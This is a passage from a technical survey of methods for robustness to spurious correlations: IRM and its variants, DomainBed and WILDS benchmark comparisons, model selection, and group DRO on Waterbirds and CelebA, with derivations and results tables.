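The square root is real and non-zero only if $a^2>1/2$, which requires $\alpha$ below 0.146 or above 0.854. The extra solutions therefore do not exist at the 25% label noise used in Colored MNIST. At 10% noise they do exist, and the one with positive $w_2$ has weights 0.625 and 0.331, which give the outputs in the table. The logistic loss has the same problem when $\alpha$ is below 0.077.

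Collecting more environments does not help, because the extra solutions satisfy the condition for every value of $\beta$. Scalar IRM selects the one that uses colour as long as $\beta$ averages less than about 0.29 in training, because that solution then has a lower training loss than the truly invariant predictor. As the penalty weight $\lambda$ grows from zero, the solution moves smoothly from ERM's to scalar IRM's, so a stronger penalty increases the reliance on colour.

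The problem was milder in neural networks trained on the actual images. With 10% label noise, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed colour separately from shape, as the two-bit problem does.

IRM can also fail without the scalar restriction, because the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is not always the best one in other environments. Kamath and colleagues constructed a problem with two invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by environment. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, whose loss approaches 0.5 in the worst case.

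Exact constraints are also fragile with limited data. In three environments with $\alpha=0.25$, scalar IRM found the right predictor. When the researchers changed the probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error, it returned the predictor that always outputs 0. IRMv1 tolerated the same change at moderate values of $\lambda$, but its predictor abruptly collapsed to 0 as $\lambda$ rose.

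### How many environments a linear model needs

The two-bit problem has only one shortcut feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied problems with many. In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and nature generates the features from it:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_c,\sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_e).$$

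The core features $z_c$ have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The $d_e$ shortcut features $z_e$ have a different mean and variance in each. The learner receives only the mixture $x$, but can in principle recover both kinds of feature from it. It has unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments.

If $f$ is linear, IRM finds the best predictor based on core features if and only if

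$$E>d_e,$$

apart from degenerate cases. With fewer environments, some combination of shortcut features looks invariant. Suppose there are two shortcut features with variance 1, and that their means for the positive class are (1, 2) in one environment and (2, 1) in another. Their sum divided by $\sqrt2$ has a mean of 2.12 in both, so the same classifier on this sum is optimal in both. It would be right 98% of the time. A core feature whose mean is one standard deviation from zero gives only 84%.

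Since IRM picks the invariant predictor with the lowest loss, it will use the sum. In a new environment where the means are (−1, −1), a classifier based on the sum alone is right only 8% of the time. A third training environment with means (1, 1) would prevent this, because the scaled sum has a mean of 1.41 there, and no other combination of the two features has equal means in all three environments either.

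The general proof looks for a direction $p$ that satisfies

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu$$

in every training environment, with the same number $\tilde\mu$. The best weight for the feature $p^\top z_e$ is twice its mean divided by its variance, or $2\tilde\mu$, which does not depend on the environment. Each environment adds one equation, and $p$ has $d_e$ coordinates, so a solution exists when $E\le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that a predictor using only shortcut features can satisfy IRM's constraint. It makes fewer errors than the best core-feature predictor wherever the shortcut is strong enough.

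This result is discouraging for images, because they may contain many shortcut features and a developer may have data from only a handful of hospitals or camera locations. Even having more environments than shortcut features is not always enough. Scalar IRM fails on the two-bit problem, which has two environments and one shortcut feature. This failure doesn't contradict the proof that IRM succeeds, because the proof assumes Gaussian features.

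### A network that is invariant only near its training data

Deep networks can also learn nonlinear representations, so they can satisfy the penalty without learning a generally invariant rule. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved this by constructing such a predictor. They drew a ball around the shortcut features' mean in each environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples. The predictor uses only core features for inputs inside the balls, but uses all the features for inputs outside them, with the weights that ERM would choose.

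When the shortcut features have variance 1, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 shortcut features and $\epsilon=2$, this is about four in a million. The IRMv1 penalty is proportional to at most the square of this share, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of features and the size of their means. The predictor therefore looks almost perfectly invariant in training. In a new environment whose mean is far from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the shortcut correlation also reverses strongly enough there, it is wrong on nearly every example.

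The theorem proves that such a network exists and that the IRMv1 objective has nearly the same value for it as for the right one, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. The construction would not work on Colored MNIST, because red and green versions of every digit occur in all its environments. The theorem is more relevant to data from hospitals whose images are easy to tell apart.

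### Other conditions to match across environments

Several methods replace IRM's constraint. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed making the loss itself equal in all environments. Their practical method, V-REx, adds the variance of the environments' losses to the objective:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big),$$

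where $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty. A predictor that uses an unstable shortcut usually has a lower loss where the shortcut is stronger, so the penalty discourages it. Reducing the variance can mean raising the loss in the easiest environment.

A related version minimises the worst loss over weighted combinations of the environments, where the weights sum to 1 but may be negative. With two environments and a minimum weight of −1, it minimises twice the larger loss minus the smaller one. In effect, this prepares the model for an environment that differs from the easier one in the same direction as the harder one, but by twice as much.

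Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, started from the gradient condition. For squared loss, it requires $\mathbb E[f(X)Y]=\mathbb E[f(X)^2]$ in each environment, but the value the two sides share can differ between environments. Their alternative, MRI-v1, requires $\mathbb E[f(X)Y]$ to be the same in every environment. In linear problems, this removes all the shortcut features if there are more environments than shortcut features and the data are sufficiently varied. Unlike the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, their result does not assume Gaussian features.

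Each condition can be solved exactly for two of the small problems described so far, the two-bit problem with 10% label noise and Example 1 from the original IRM paper. In Example 1, $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ differs between the two environments.

| Condition, enforced exactly | Two bits, 10% label noise | Regression with unequal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Zero gradient (IRMv1) | Shape and colour | $X_1$, the right answer |
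| Equal losses (V-REx) | Shape only, the right answer | $X_2$, the shortcut |
| Equal $\mathbb E[f(X)Y]$ (MRI-v1) | Shape only, the right answer | Always 0 |

In the regression problem, the predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has a mean squared error of

$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b-1)^2+(b-1)^2\big]+b^2.$$

This is the same for both values of $\sigma^2$ only if the expression in square brackets is zero, which requires $a=0$ and $b=1$. Requiring equal losses therefore selects the predictor $X_2$, whose error is 1 in both environments. V-REx rejects the right predictor, $X_1$, because its error equals the noise variance, which differs between environments. MRI-v1 fails because $\mathbb E[f(X)Y]=(a+2b)\sigma^2$ is equal in both environments only if $a=-2b$, and the best predictor of that form is zero.

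The assumptions behind these methods explain the pattern. V-REx assumes that a predictor using only core features is equally accurate in every environment. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a poor fit from noise in the data, and that IRM has the advantage when some environments are noisier. MRI-v1 assumes that the distributions of the labels and of the core features stay the same across environments. These are strong assumptions for medical data, because hospitals differ in how common a disease is and how reliably they label it, as the pneumonia study illustrated.

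Unlike IRM, V-REx protects against covariate shift (a change in how often different inputs occur while the probability of each label given the input stays the same) if such changes affect the loss in training. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx did significantly better than IRM on modified versions of Colored MNIST and on simulated robotics tasks that combined covariate shift with an unstable shortcut. But the negative results also apply to V-REx, since Rosenfeld and colleagues extended all their theorems to this kind of penalty.

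### Better optimisation

Some of IRMv1's failures come from the way developers enforce the constraint. Adding a squared penalty works exactly only as the penalty weight goes to infinity, and large weights make training unstable. Huh and Baidya instead used the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a second term for each constraint:

$$\min_f\ R(f)+\mu\lVert c(f)\rVert^2+\nu^\top c(f).$$

Here $R$ is the average training loss, and $c(f)$ lists how far the predictor is from satisfying each constraint. The multipliers $\nu$ start at zero and accumulate the remaining violations during training, so the weight on an unmet constraint keeps growing while $\mu$ can stay near 10. The table shows results on the original Colored MNIST for one choice of settings.

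| Method | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 1.44 |
| IRMv1, squared penalty | 23% | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 0.69 |
| MRI-v1, squared penalty | 63% | 0.66 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 65% | 0.64 |
| ERM on data where colour is uninformative | 74% | 0.58 |

With the squared penalty, IRMv1 often ended up at the predictor that always outputs zero. This explains its loss of 0.69, which is the loss for a constant prediction of 50%. The augmented Lagrangian raised IRMv1's accuracy to 66% but left its loss unchanged, so its confidence was still poor. As in the two-bit problem, accuracy alone can make a predictor look more invariant than it is.

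A better optimiser can't fix a constraint that permits the wrong solution. On a version of Colored MNIST with 10% label noise, IRMv1 with the augmented Lagrangian reached 91% test accuracy, but its test loss was 0.47, compared with 0.29 for MRI-v1. Starting from richer features also makes training easier, and the pretraining experiments with nine penalty methods showed that it can help. But this approach assumes that the initial network already represents the core features, and it leaves the constraint unchanged.

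### When an invariance penalty helps

Whether invariance is the right goal depends on the environments in which the model might be used. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) gives a condition under which an invariant predictor has the lowest possible worst-case loss, even in nonlinear problems. The condition is that every possible environment has a modified version, also among the possible environments, in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide.

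One example is a dog photographed on grass. A photographer could reproduce the light and wind in a studio, so that the dog looks the same but the background is blank. If studio pictures are among the possible inputs, a predictor based on the animal's appearance alone is optimal in the worst case. But if every input shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background always adds information, and ignoring it makes the model worse.

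Even when invariance is the right goal, IRM is useful only if ERM would not reach the same predictor. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how much data the two methods need. Under covariate shift, with environments that contain the same range of inputs, both approach the best predictor as the data grow. To get within $\nu$ of the lowest possible loss with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

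$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}\ \text{examples for ERM},\qquad \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal H|}{\delta}\ \text{for IRM},$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidate predictors, assumed to be large, and $L$ is a bound on the loss. For a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the requirement for IRM is only 4% higher, so neither method has a real advantage.

The result differs when the shortcut feature is an effect of the label, as colour is in Colored MNIST, or when a hidden variable (a confounder) influences both. ERM then keeps using the shortcut no matter how much data it is trained on, but IRM gets within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the right weights with a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Halving the distance therefore takes up to 16 times as much data. The proof covers linear and polynomial relationships and requires sufficiently varied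 environments. For polynomials of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, the required number of environments grows as $n^p$.

Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples. IRM had a lower test error than ERM when colour depended on the label, on a confounder or on both. With a confounder alone, IRM's error was 45%, only slightly better than guessing, while ERM's was about 70%. The two methods performed similarly in the fourth version, where the researchers created covariate shift by colouring digits at random and then keeping mostly the images whose colour matched the label.

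The covariate shift version resembles ordinary photographs, which people label by looking at the object. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) report that both methods fail on it. The earlier theory guaranteed success only when there was enough data and the candidates included the right predictor. To explain the failure, they studied classification problems where the core features carry as much information about the label as the whole input does.

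In one example, the label equals a core bit, and a shortcut bit usually matches it. A linear classifier that gives the core bit a weight of 1 and the shortcut bit a weight of 0.9 makes no errors in any training environment, so it is optimal in all of them. Even infinitely many such environments can't rule it out. But if the shortcut feature later takes a value of 5, the classifier's output no longer depends on the core bit.

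Their fix adds an information bottleneck, a preference for representations that retain little information about the input. In this example, a representation of only the core bit takes two values, while the weighted sum of both bits takes four, so the bottleneck favours the core bit. They proved that combining invariance with this preference works in linear classification whether or not the core features contain all the information about the label. The guarantee requires the core features to cover the same range of values in training and use. Without that overlap, no algorithm can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere.

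An environment's average gradient can be close to zero when large gradients from individual examples cancel out, as in the two-bit problem. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, train a second network to give difficult examples more weight within each environment, and use these weights in both the prediction loss and the invariance penalty.

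They tested the method on artificial data in which a core feature agreed with the label 80% of the time. In the hardest setting, the shortcut agreed with the label in 99.9% and 90% of examples in the two training environments, but in 20% and 0.1% in the test environments, which also had noisier features. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Setting | Weights in the prediction loss only | Weights in the loss and the penalty |
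|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| Medium | 65.0% | 70.5% |
| Hard | 60.5% | 68.4% |

Using the same weights for both terms helped most in the hard setting. It also spread the weights over more examples. The effective sample size was 70% of the data with the full method, compared with 8% when the penalty ignored the weights. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using more of the data. Both columns include an invariance penalty, so the comparison supports calculating the penalty this way but does not measure its advantage over ERM.

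## DomainBed and WILDS: the remedies on naturally varying data

Researchers developed IRM and its variants mostly on artificial data with a known shortcut. Real data from different hospitals or cameras differ in many ways at once, and developers rarely know which features will stay reliable. Researchers study this problem under the name domain generalisation. They train a model on data from several environments and test it on another environment from which it has seen no data, not even unlabelled examples. The main benchmarks are DomainBed and WILDS, two collections of data sets, and ordinary training (ERM) has been hard to beat on both.

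### Nine methods on seven data sets

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, data sets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. The initial release had seven image data sets and nine methods. These included ERM, IRM and group DRO, which in DomainBed treats each environment as a group and gives more weight to groups with larger losses. Four other methods try to give the network's features the same distribution in every environment, one trains the network on blends of images from different environments, and one trains it to transfer from some training environments to others.

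For each method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy when each environment serves as the test environment in turn. They chose the networks for these results using held-out data from the training environments.

| Data set | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
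|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| PACS | Photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch | 85.7% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.9% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera trap | 47.2% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
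| DomainNet | Style of picture | 41.2% | 35.7% | 33.7% |
| Average | | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% |

The method with the best average, CORAL, reached 67.2%, so no method was clearly ahead of ERM. IRM and group DRO averaged lower than ERM mostly because of DomainNet. On the other data sets, their results were within two points of ERM's.

ERM also beat the best published results on four of the data sets, for example with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning and strong data augmentation (randomly altering the training images), and they note that other methods might also improve with these techniques. Augmentation can itself act as a remedy, because randomly changing colours, for example, makes colour a less useful cue. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used no augmentation on the two MNIST data sets, where it could have directly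 removed the planted difference.

### Choosing a model without the test environment

In ordinary machine learning, developers choose hyperparameters and the moment to stop training by measuring accuracy on held-out examples like those in the test. In domain generalisation, they have no such examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for this choice, which is called model selection:

- **Training-environment validation:** hold out a fifth of each training environment, pool these examples, and choose the network with the highest accuracy on them.
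- **Leave-one-environment-out validation:** train several networks with the same settings, each without one of the training environments, and test each network on the environment it missed. Choose the settings with the best average and retrain on all the training environments.
- **Test-environment validation:** choose the network with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment. Each method could consult these data only 20 times, once for each combination of settings, and only at the end of training.

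Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-environment validation a valid way to benchmark methods, because it requires test data. It does show whether a method produced a good network that the other selection rules did not select.

| Validation data | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven | Group DRO, all seven | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Group DRO, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
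| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| One training environment left out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% | 32.2% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |

All nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST with training-environment validation. As in the original experiment, colour matches the label for 90%, 80% and 10% of the images in the three environments, and digit shape matches it for 75% in each. When the 10% environment is used for testing, a network that predicts from colour has higher validation accuracy than one that predicts from shape, so this validation method selects the colour network, which then scores 10% on the test environment.

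If either of the other environments is the test environment, the training data include the reversed colours. Colour then matches the label for only 45% or 50% of the validation images, so the rule prefers a network that follows shape, which can reach 75% in the test. The expected average is

$$\frac{10\%+75\%+75\%}{3}\approx 53\%,$$

which is close to the observed 52%. The training objective hardly matters here. IRM may produce a network that ignores colour, but validation rejects it in favour of one that doesn't, such as a network trained with a very small penalty weight. Validation on the training environments assumes that the test data will be similar, and IRM is meant for cases where they are not.

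Choosing settings by validating on a left-out training environment makes the results on Colored MNIST worse. Suppose the test environment is the one where colour matches the label 90% of the time, which leaves the 80% and reversed environments for training. A network trained only on the 80% environment will tend to follow colour and score about 10% on the reversed one, while a network trained only on the reversed environment will score about 20% on the 80% one. A network that has learned almost nothing scores 50% on both, so this rule can favour settings that prevent learning. IRM can't help during this validation either, because it works by comparing training environments and here it has only one.

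When the researchers used data from the test environment to select models, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 58.5% for ERM. IRM had therefore produced networks that relied much less on colour, but a developer would need data from the test environment to identify them. This result also explains IRM's small lead in the average over all seven data sets. Without Colored MNIST, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%, even with this selection method.

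Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its hyperparameters. They also recommend that researchers label any result that depended on test-environment data. The original IRM experiment on Colored MNIST produced such a result, because its settings came from a search that used the test environment.

### Tissue slides and camera traps

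WILDS (Koh et al., 2021) contains data sets from practical applications. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) counts ten of them and reports that large performance gaps remain on these natural distribution shifts, even for methods that do well on synthetic tasks.

The Camelyon17 data set contains tissue images from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. A model trains on slides from some of the hospitals and must work on slides from another. In iWildCam, the environments are the locations of camera traps. The training images come from 243 locations, and the labels cover 182 species (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*). The usual score is macro F1, which balances missed animals against false detections for each species and then gives every species equal weight.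 A model therefore can't get a high score just by recognising common species and empty pictures.

iWildCam has separate tests for new images from the training cameras and for images from unfamiliar cameras. It also provides validation images from cameras that supplied no training data, which allows developers to choose a model by its performance at unfamiliar locations. This helps only if the shortcut is weak enough at the validation locations. On Colored MNIST, an extra validation environment where colour matched the label 80% of the time would still favour colour over shape.

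*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including the original WILDS paper, which suggest that none of the proposed methods consistently outperforms ERM on DomainBed or WILDS. The methods include IRM and group DRO.

### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

ERM can do well on a new environment because it has avoided shortcuts, or because its shortcuts still work there. *Spawrious* (2023) argues that Colored MNIST is the only data set in DomainBed or WILDS with explicit spurious correlations that break at test time. For example, one WILDS data set of satellite images has different proportions of labels in Africa and elsewhere. But the main difference between its training and test images is that the test images are several years newer, so they do not reverse the correlation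 between region and label.

*OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift that help explain the results. In a diversity shift, the test data contain values of a feature that were absent from training, such as sketches when all the training images were photographs or cartoons. In a correlation shift, the same values occur in the training and test data, but their link with the label changes, as with the colours in Colored MNIST. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that IRM is effective only for correlation shifts and that methods good at one kind of shift tend to do poorly on the other. Averaging a method's results over both kinds can therefore hide its advantage on the kind it was designed for.

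*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) ran a more direct test by planting a correlation in real clinical data. The remedies significantly outperformed ERM only when the planted correlation was extreme. In those cases, ERM relied on the correlation completely and did worse than guessing when it reversed. Even then, the remedies did much worse than ERM trained on data without the planted correlation. The choice of benchmark can therefore explain only part of the remedies' poor record.

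### Accuracy on the line

A test for whether a benchmark punishes shortcuts comes from comparing many models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models with higher i.i.d. accuracy also tended to have higher o.o.d. accuracy, across a wide range of models and data sets. The relationship is close to a straight line after a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

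$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{i.i.d. accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{o.o.d. accuracy}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function and $a$ is a positive constant. Some researchers took this pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that if the o.o.d. test reverses a useful spurious correlation, a model that relies on it more should do better on the i.i.d. test and worse on the o.o.d. test. In Colored MNIST with reversed test colours, a model that follows colour for half the images and shape for the rest would score 80% on the i.i.d. test and 42.5% on the o.o.d. test, while one that always follows shape would score 75% on both.

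They derived the conditions under which a distribution shift can reveal reliance on spurious features, and showed that a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy ("accuracy on the line") should not occur when these conditions hold. They call a benchmark without such a shift misspecified. Most of the leading data sets they examined, including many from DomainBed and WILDS, showed accuracy on the line, so ERM's success on those data sets is weak evidence that it avoids shortcuts.

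Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the team found harmful correlations in CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. The team recommends choosing benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line and not averaging results across data sets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* also suggests building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change many correlations at once.

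Noise could also weaken the correlation, so the absence of a line does not prove that a benchmark is good. The result also depends on which models researchers compare. If every model relies on a shortcut to the same extent, differences in their accuracy will come from something else and may still form a line.

### Failures hidden in the average

A data set that shows accuracy on the line can still contain many examples on which models with better i.i.d. accuracy have worse o.o.d. accuracy. In the follow-up study on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of a given size with the lowest possible correlation between i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

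| Data set | Test examples | Size of subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 |

For Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 on all the test images but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. The excluded images looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. For the X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the area around it).

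Finding negative correlations is not surprising in itself, since the algorithm looked for them, but the researchers measured them on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The method does not identify the feature responsible, so a person must still examine the subset to decide whether the models used a shortcut. The subset in PACS was small, which suggests that PACS is one of the least suitable of these data sets for testing remedies for shortcuts.

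### Results since DomainBed

Later work has made ERM a stronger baseline. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) improved the training procedure without changing ERM's objective. They trained for longer where this helped, retrained on the validation data after choosing the settings, started from better pretrained weights and averaged the network's parameters over the course of training. On five DomainBed data sets, this raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 64.2% to 68.9%. A larger network, a vision transformer with different pretraining, reached 78.6%.

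High scores for large pretrained models may be weak evidence that they generalise to unfamiliar data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the environments in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that the benchmarks have become too easy for these models, possibly because the models' pretraining data overlapped with the test data.

IRM still performs worse than ERM in the June 2026 comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. The table shows their figures beside the 2020 results for the same four data sets, all with ResNet-50 and training-environment validation.

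| | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2020 | 85.7% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 60.4% |
| IRM, 2020 | 84.4% | 66.6% | 47.9% | 35.7% | 58.7% |
| ERM, 2026 | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| IRM, 2026 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 30.6% | 52.2% |

ERM's results barely changed, but IRM's average is more than six points lower in the newer comparison. Differences in tuning could explain this, so the direction of the gap between ERM and IRM is more reliable than its size. On PACS, more than half of the gap comes from tests on sketches, where ERM scored 77.1% and IRM 71.1%. Testing on sketches is a diversity shift, where IRM is not expected to have an advantage.

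Nguyen and colleagues argue that requiring invariance across all environments can discard useful information. Suppose one feature predicts the label in two environments and is noise in two others, while a second feature does the reverse. If a representation must have the same distribution given the label in all four environments, it can't keep the full predictive value of both features. Their method uses several small networks, called experts, and matches features only between the environments that each expert handles. With the same architecture on PACS, accuracy was 89.1% without matching, 87.1% with matching across all environments and 90.9% with their selective method. The experiment does not test IRM, which uses a different invariance condition.

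## Waterbirds and CelebA: group distributionally robust optimisation

In the DomainBed comparison, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) did no better than ordinary training (ERM) when each group was a whole environment, such as all the sketches. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied a case where the developer has identified the shortcut feature in advance and labelled it in every training example. Each group can then combine one class label with one value of that feature, and training minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss. Earlier work had mostly applied such objectives to models that could not fit their training data perfectly, but large neural networks can, which changes how well the method works.

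### Three data sets with labelled groups

To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset, which supplies each bird's species and outline, and pasted them onto backgrounds from the Places dataset. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds appear in a bamboo or broadleaf forest.

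| Data set | Labels | Shortcut feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird, landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond hair, dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Negation word in the hypothesis | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word |

The other two data sets already contained their correlations. In CelebA's training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, according to the group sizes listed in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). A network can therefore be right about nearly all the men by never labelling a man as blond. In MultiNLI, 76% of the hypotheses that contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" are contradictions, because of the crowd workers' writing habits.

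In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so researchers can measure accuracy on the rare groups. To calculate average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set. They warn that choosing settings would be harder with a validation set as skewed as the training data. The 2026 paper used a skewed split with only 13 waterbirds on land for validation, so one mistake changes the accuracy on that group by almost eight percentage points.

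### From mixtures of groups to the worst group

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest expected loss over a set of possible test distributions. If the set contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, it may include implausible ones, and training for those can make the model worse on realistic data. Group DRO limits the set to mixtures of the training groups, so the proportions of the groups can change while the distribution within each group stays the same.

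Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss on group $g$ for a network with parameters $\theta$, and let $q_g$ be that group's share of the test data. The expected test loss is then $\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)$. With $m$ groups, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta),$$

where $\Delta_m$ contains every list of $m$ non-negative shares that add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when the worst group has all the weight. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 2.0, an equal mixture has a loss of 1.1, and the worst mixture consists entirely of the second group, with a loss of 2.0.

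ERM keeps $q$ at the training proportions, which gives waterbirds on land a weight of only 1.2%.

### The algorithm

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and updates the weights and the network in turn. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with the same probability for every group.
2. Choose a training example $(x,y)$ at random from that group.
3. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of the loss times a step size: $q_g\leftarrow q_g\exp\big(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big)$.
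4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples, which can contain several groups. Suppose there are two groups with weights of 0.5 each, their average losses are 0.2 and 2.0, and the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.1. The third step gives

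$$0.5\,e^{0.1\times0.2}=0.510,\qquad 0.5\,e^{0.1\times2.0}=0.611.$$

Dividing by the sum, 1.121, gives new weights of 0.455 and 0.545, so the network's next update depends slightly more on the second group. If neither loss changed, the second group's weight would reach 0.86 after ten rounds and 0.97 after twenty. Normally the second group's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights stop changing when the two losses are equal.

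An earlier algorithm for group DRO switched to the group with the highest average loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Gradual updates are more stable and add less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. They also come with a guarantee for convex losses, whose graphs curve upwards everywhere or are straight. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps and the lowest possible worst-group loss. Then

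$$\mathbb E[\varepsilon_T]\le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}},$$

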